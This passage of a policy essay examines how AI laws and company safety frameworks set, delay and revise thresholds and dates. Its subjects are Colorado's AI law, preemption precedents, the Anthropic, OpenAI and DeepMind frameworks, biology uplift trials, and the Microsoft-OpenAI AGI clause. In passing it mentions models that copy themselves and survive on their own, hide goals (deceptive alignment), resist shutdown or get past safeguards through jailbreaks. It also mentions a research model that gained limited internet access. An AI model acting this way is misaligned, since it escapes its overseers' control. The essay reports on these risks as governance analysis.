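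Technology companies and other businesses campaigned to weaken the law, while consumer and labour groups defended it. In August 2025, during a special session called mainly to deal with the state budget, legislators tried to negotiate a replacement. The talks failed, so legislators postponed the law's start date to 30 June 2026. They did not tie the delay to any measure of whether companies were ready.

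In May 2026, weeks before the new date, legislators replaced the law with a narrower one due to take effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies mainly on telling people when AI affects an important decision about them and explaining decisions that go against them. The outcome is "extended, then replaced", although the replacement was a lighter rule, not a new exemption.

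The governor had asked for changes from the beginning, and legislators may have improved an unclear law, so this was not simply a broken promise. But the original date gave the law's defenders little protection. The law would have taken effect by default, yet its opponents twice won the majority they needed to stop it.

### Would an end date make preemption safe?

Supporters of temporary preemption argue that an end date limits the damage if they are wrong. In their view, companies would get one set of rules while the technology is changing quickly, Congress would have time to learn, and the states would eventually get their powers back. Opponents expect Congress to renew the ban because companies will have built their businesses around it by the time it expires.

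The ban on Internet access taxes, which some cite as a precedent for a ban on state AI laws, also began with a three-year term, but it became permanent despite organised opposition from the states. Few states acted even when it lapsed. If the same happened with AI, a formal lapse might change very little.

Credit reporting is a closer parallel, because it involved consumer protection rather than taxes. In 1996 Congress stopped states from adding to certain federal rules on credit reports, but set this preemption to end on 1 January 2004. Lenders and credit bureaus lobbied to keep it. Four weeks before the deadline, Congress made it permanent in a law that also gave consumers free annual credit reports and new protection against identity theft.

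Both precedents show that temporary preemption can become permanent. The credit law also shows that an end date can be useful even when preemption survives, because consumer groups got something in return.

AI preemption could still turn out differently from the Internet tax ban. Few voters noticed the tax ban, whereas a serious AI accident could make renewing preemption politically difficult. Some AI companies also want more regulation, so the industry might not campaign together. And the Great American AI Act draft would make Congress renew federal duties along with preemption, a requirement the tax ban lacked. But these differences don't make the return of state powers reliable enough for the end date to be the main safeguard. Legislators who give up state laws for three years should make sure the federal duties are worth having from the first day.

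### Dates that have not arrived

Several of these promises can't yet be counted as kept or broken because their dates haven't arrived. Colorado's replacement law is due to start in January 2027, Utah's scheme is due to expire in July 2027, and the extra time for older general-purpose models in the EU runs out in August 2027. The EU's new dates for high-risk systems are December 2027 and August 2028. Its original date for high-risk uses, August 2026, counts as postponed, but that is little evidence of whether the EU will keep the new dates.

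## Company commitments and contracts triggered by AI capability

AI companies have promised to tighten their own rules at capability thresholds, and no legislature has to vote on these promises. In a safety framework, a company names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and states what it will do once one of its models has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 companies. Eight set conditions for halting development, and all 12 explain how the company may revise its framework. California requires large developers to publish a framework and New York soon will, but both states let developers set the thresholds.

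This gives AI companies more control than the firms in earlier sections had. Tesla could time its 200,000th sale, but it could not change the sales threshold. An AI company writes the threshold, tests the model, and decides whether the model has crossed it, and it can change the threshold before deciding.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust must also approve any decision to go ahead that rests largely on the argument that other companies' models would pose similar dangers anyway. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations to the company's leaders. At Google DeepMind, the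 decision also depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### Anthropic's thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. It grouped safeguards against misuse and theft into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

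Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, including five times in 2026. The table shows the revisions that most affected the thresholds and the promised responses.

| Date | Change | What came next | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt more tests, instead of automatically needing stricter safeguards | An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | At the level first chosen, this ability did not justify the stricter safeguards |
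| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the likeliest route to misuse |
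| February 2026 | Replaced binding safeguards for future levels with company plans and recommendations for the whole industry | No particular model | One company pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | METR's report on Claude Mythos 5, two weeks later | The new wording followed the real threat more closely |
| July 2026 | AI that merely offset a slowdown in research would not meet the threshold for automated research | The cut-off date for a risk report, a week later | Such a trend might continue without speeding up |

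Anthropic releases models so often that almost any revision will come shortly before a release, which weakens the short gaps as evidence of bad faith. A better test is whether the next model would have triggered the promise Anthropic had just relaxed. No public evidence suggests that the upgraded Sonnet was close to the old self-copying threshold. But Opus 4 was the first model to get level 3 safeguards, so the promises Anthropic changed in March and May 2025 were both about to apply for the first time.

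Anthropic's reason for the May 2025 change is at least specific enough to dispute. Its main worry at level 3 was that many people with modest skills would get help with known weapons. It thought they were more likely to get that help through a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, than from an employee who had stolen the model. The reason for the March change explains why the old promise was awkward to keep, but not why outsiders should have had less notice of the next set of tests.

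The February 2026 rewrite was the largest change. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels" and gave three main reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and one company probably could not build the strongest safeguards alone. The RAND Corporation had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could meet them easily, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

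This resembles the case of a government that announces it will close a factory and then finds closure too expensive. Anthropic expected to lose its place at the frontier if it kept its promise while less careful companies carried on. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe. Anthropic would need good evidence about other companies to judge whether either condition holds, and it concedes that it will often lack that evidence.

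GovAI, an AI governance research group, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow. But it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The original policy was supposed to bind Anthropic when safeguards put it at a competitive disadvantage, and the rewrite removed most of that constraint before anyone could see whether Anthropic would abide by it.

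### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated the risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical. The entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists these limits and an advisory group among the framework's main provisions.

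OpenAI replaced these limits in April 2025. The old limits applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a highly capable model with good safeguards could have passed under either rule. Fortune (2025) made the change sound larger than it was by reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, having previously refused to release anything above medium. OpenAI did weaken its commitment by dropping the requirement to rate the remaining risk. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible but "not much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

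The same revision allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

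OpenAI released its o3 model the day after the revision. Two months before the revision, it had said that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, so it expected to reach the high threshold soon. Its broader reason for the change was that safety would increasingly depend on safeguards as models improved. That is true, but a company that wanted to release a model its old rules might have blocked would give the same reason.

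OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, leaving it to its terms of service and monitoring. Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, meaning models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)). Both companies had access to much the same public research, so at least one of these changes reflected a judgement about what a framework is for, and probably little new evidence about persuasion.

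Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February and September 2025, and April 2026. The first version defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research. The second added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that differ from its developers'. In the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind (2025) "sharpened" the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment. A month earlier, its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Sharper definitions may be easier to test, but they can exclude models that the vaguer ones would have covered.

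The April 2026 version seems stricter because it adds "tracked" levels in some areas and a stronger security standard. Google DeepMind announced it only in a note added to its September 2025 post.

OpenAI has also tightened some rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices meet the new laws in California and the EU, and said its own framework went beyond them. That November, *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, and required reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. OpenAI had just paused its most advanced training for 11 days because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. That incident prompted the November changes, and no model had to cross a numbered threshold first.

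### When a crossing cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without concluding that the model needed them. The company had not established that Opus 4 could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule this out. In July OpenAI also applied its safeguards for high capability to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

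Both companies treated doubt as a reason to apply the stricter rule. Congress did the opposite for commercial spaceflight, extending the exemption because it was unsure the industry was ready. Anthropic had made the stricter rule its default in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. It later described the cost of the level 3 safeguards as reasonable, so its caution is weaker evidence of what a company will do when a safeguard is very expensive.

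It is still unclear how much biological risk the models pose. Anthropic writes that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high either, because a written test leaves out most of what makes laboratory work difficult. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as well as expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems.

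In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues directly tested whether AI models give novices practical help with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the Internet or the Internet alone. The participants then attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled part of the work of building a virus. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

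The models may still have helped. Only about nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks, so even if the AI group had produced twice as many finishers as the other group, the difference could have been due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

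The trial shows that a model can score high on a written test without giving a beginner much practical help. Participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial can't show whether the same is true of later ones. Anthropic complains that laboratory trials in general have this problem, because stronger models are available by the time a trial ends. A threshold that depends on such trials will always rest on evidence about older models.

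Anthropic now has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19's. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

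The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the second judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but he doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. If a model crossed the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to send policymakers proposals for detecting such weapons early. For the industry as a whole, it recommends security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers. Because its own two plans differ little, Anthropic has less reason to hide a crossing, but the threshold is also less useful to the public.

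### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's other main threshold is about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reaches it if it has models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the pace of progress means. Suppose a company normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, it would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary efficiency gains in one.

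In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that making research on efficiency two to three times faster with the same compute takes four to nine times as much effective labour, assuming that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments are about equally important. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she put the necessary increase at perhaps tenfold, though she called this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about twelvefold.

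Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and admitted that it was hard to put into practice. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that progress that AI merely kept steady would not count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI, because the threshold was meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. That reading is fair, but it also means that a company could depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold.

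METR's reviews show that the answer depended heavily on who was measuring. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risks from automated research were very low. In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, although other evidence suggested that the model could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks (METR, 2026).

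In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company added in the private version that it was plausible the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

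Better arithmetic would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's later estimate for progress since October 2025 was also about 2, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3. The threshold was near the middle of that range. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

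On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the prospectus with its earlier drafts. On 2 November, Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based the 10 November announcement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. On 9 November, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the threshold covers expected progress as well as the abilities of one model.

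Anthropic declared a crossing based on a forecast, whereas the models of hidden progress predict that a company with something to hide will wait until the data force it to. One explanation is that the declaration had few consequences for the company after the February rewrite. Another is that investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gave Anthropic an outside enforcer it usually lacks. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's policy page or in its newsroom. Outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic withheld the figures for future models when METR published its assessment.

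The policy is unclear about what Anthropic must do when the threshold counts as met because a model is expected to cross it, but none has yet. Anthropic must have an outside reviewer assess any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. Until a model does, the company could argue that the duty has not begun. India and the United States had a similar dispute about the consequences of a threshold that both agreed India had passed.

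Most of Anthropic's other planned responses are projects, such as recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for misconduct. At least one related project, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, was finished in October, almost three months before its target date, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic assessed the system's success itself, by comparing its results with those of the company's public rewards for finding jailbreaks.

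On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted it (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic's policy did not clearly require the delay. This is better evidence of restraint than a new paragraph in the policy, but poor evidence that the threshold worked, because Anthropic presented the delay as a voluntary step towards the legislation it wants.

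### Microsoft, OpenAI and the arrival of AGI

A capability threshold can also determine how two companies divide their profits. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The exclusion was meant to keep the most powerful technology under the control of a non-profit.

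OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that it had reached AGI, and it could have done so alone, as TechRadar noted. The declaration would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test in 2023, which defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system might meet one definition long before the other, since it could outperform most workers years before it earned that much, or earn that much by doing a few things very well.

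In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also limited what would change after verification. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until verification, but over a longer period. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI itself (TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*).

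In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, who has traced the history of the clause. Two months later they changed the deal again. OpenAI's payments would now run through 2030 whatever its technology achieved, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence through 2032 would no longer be exclusive. The payments had apparently stopped depending on AGI before any panel had ruled on it. OpenAI (2026) said the companies wanted simplicity and "greater predictability".

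EU legislators made a similar choice three months later, when they dropped the Commission's readiness finding and kept the dates. Microsoft and OpenAI could afford expert advice and had opposite interests in what a neutral panel would decide, yet both still concluded that a panel was not worth relying on. But a date works better for dividing revenue than for a safeguard, because a dangerous model may arrive well before the date.

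### Learning or retreat

The frameworks' revisions can be read in two ways. On the more favourable reading, companies wrote their first thresholds before anyone knew how to measure the relevant abilities, then corrected them. Some revisions made the frameworks stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. It is also hard to see how a company could have kept a threshold for automated research unchanged when its own experts could not agree on how to apply it.

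On the less favourable reading, companies conclude that a threshold is wrong mainly when it is about to constrain them. Anthropic changed two promises in the weeks before Opus 4, and dropped its strongest promise before reaching the levels where that promise would have been hardest to keep. OpenAI changed its release rule when it expected to reach the high threshold soon. Both companies also made some commitments depend on what competitors do, which a company under competitive pressure would want.

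These readings are compatible, since a rule's inconvenience can lead a company to notice a real flaw in it. A company's published reasons can't distinguish them, because a sincere company and an opportunistic one would give the same ones. Internal drafting dates would help more. If Anthropic's staff drafted the July 2026 wording before they had estimates for the models then in use, it is probably a correction. If they drafted it after seeing a figure of 1.97, it needs a much better defence. It matters in the same way whether OpenAI drafted its release rule before or after seeing early test results for o3.

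If companies changed thresholds only to correct mistakes, they would sometimes lower one that was too high, even when that put a finished model under stricter rules. Google DeepMind's tracked levels may be an example, if they turn out to impose duties on models the company already wanted to release.

The most useful record would show each new model's result under both the old and new wording of a threshold. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison of each version of its policy with the previous one, so anyone can see which words changed. It does not routinely show which models would have crossed a threshold under the old wording. METR has seen enough private data to attempt that analysis for the July 2026 revision, though Anthropic would have the right to redact the evidence.
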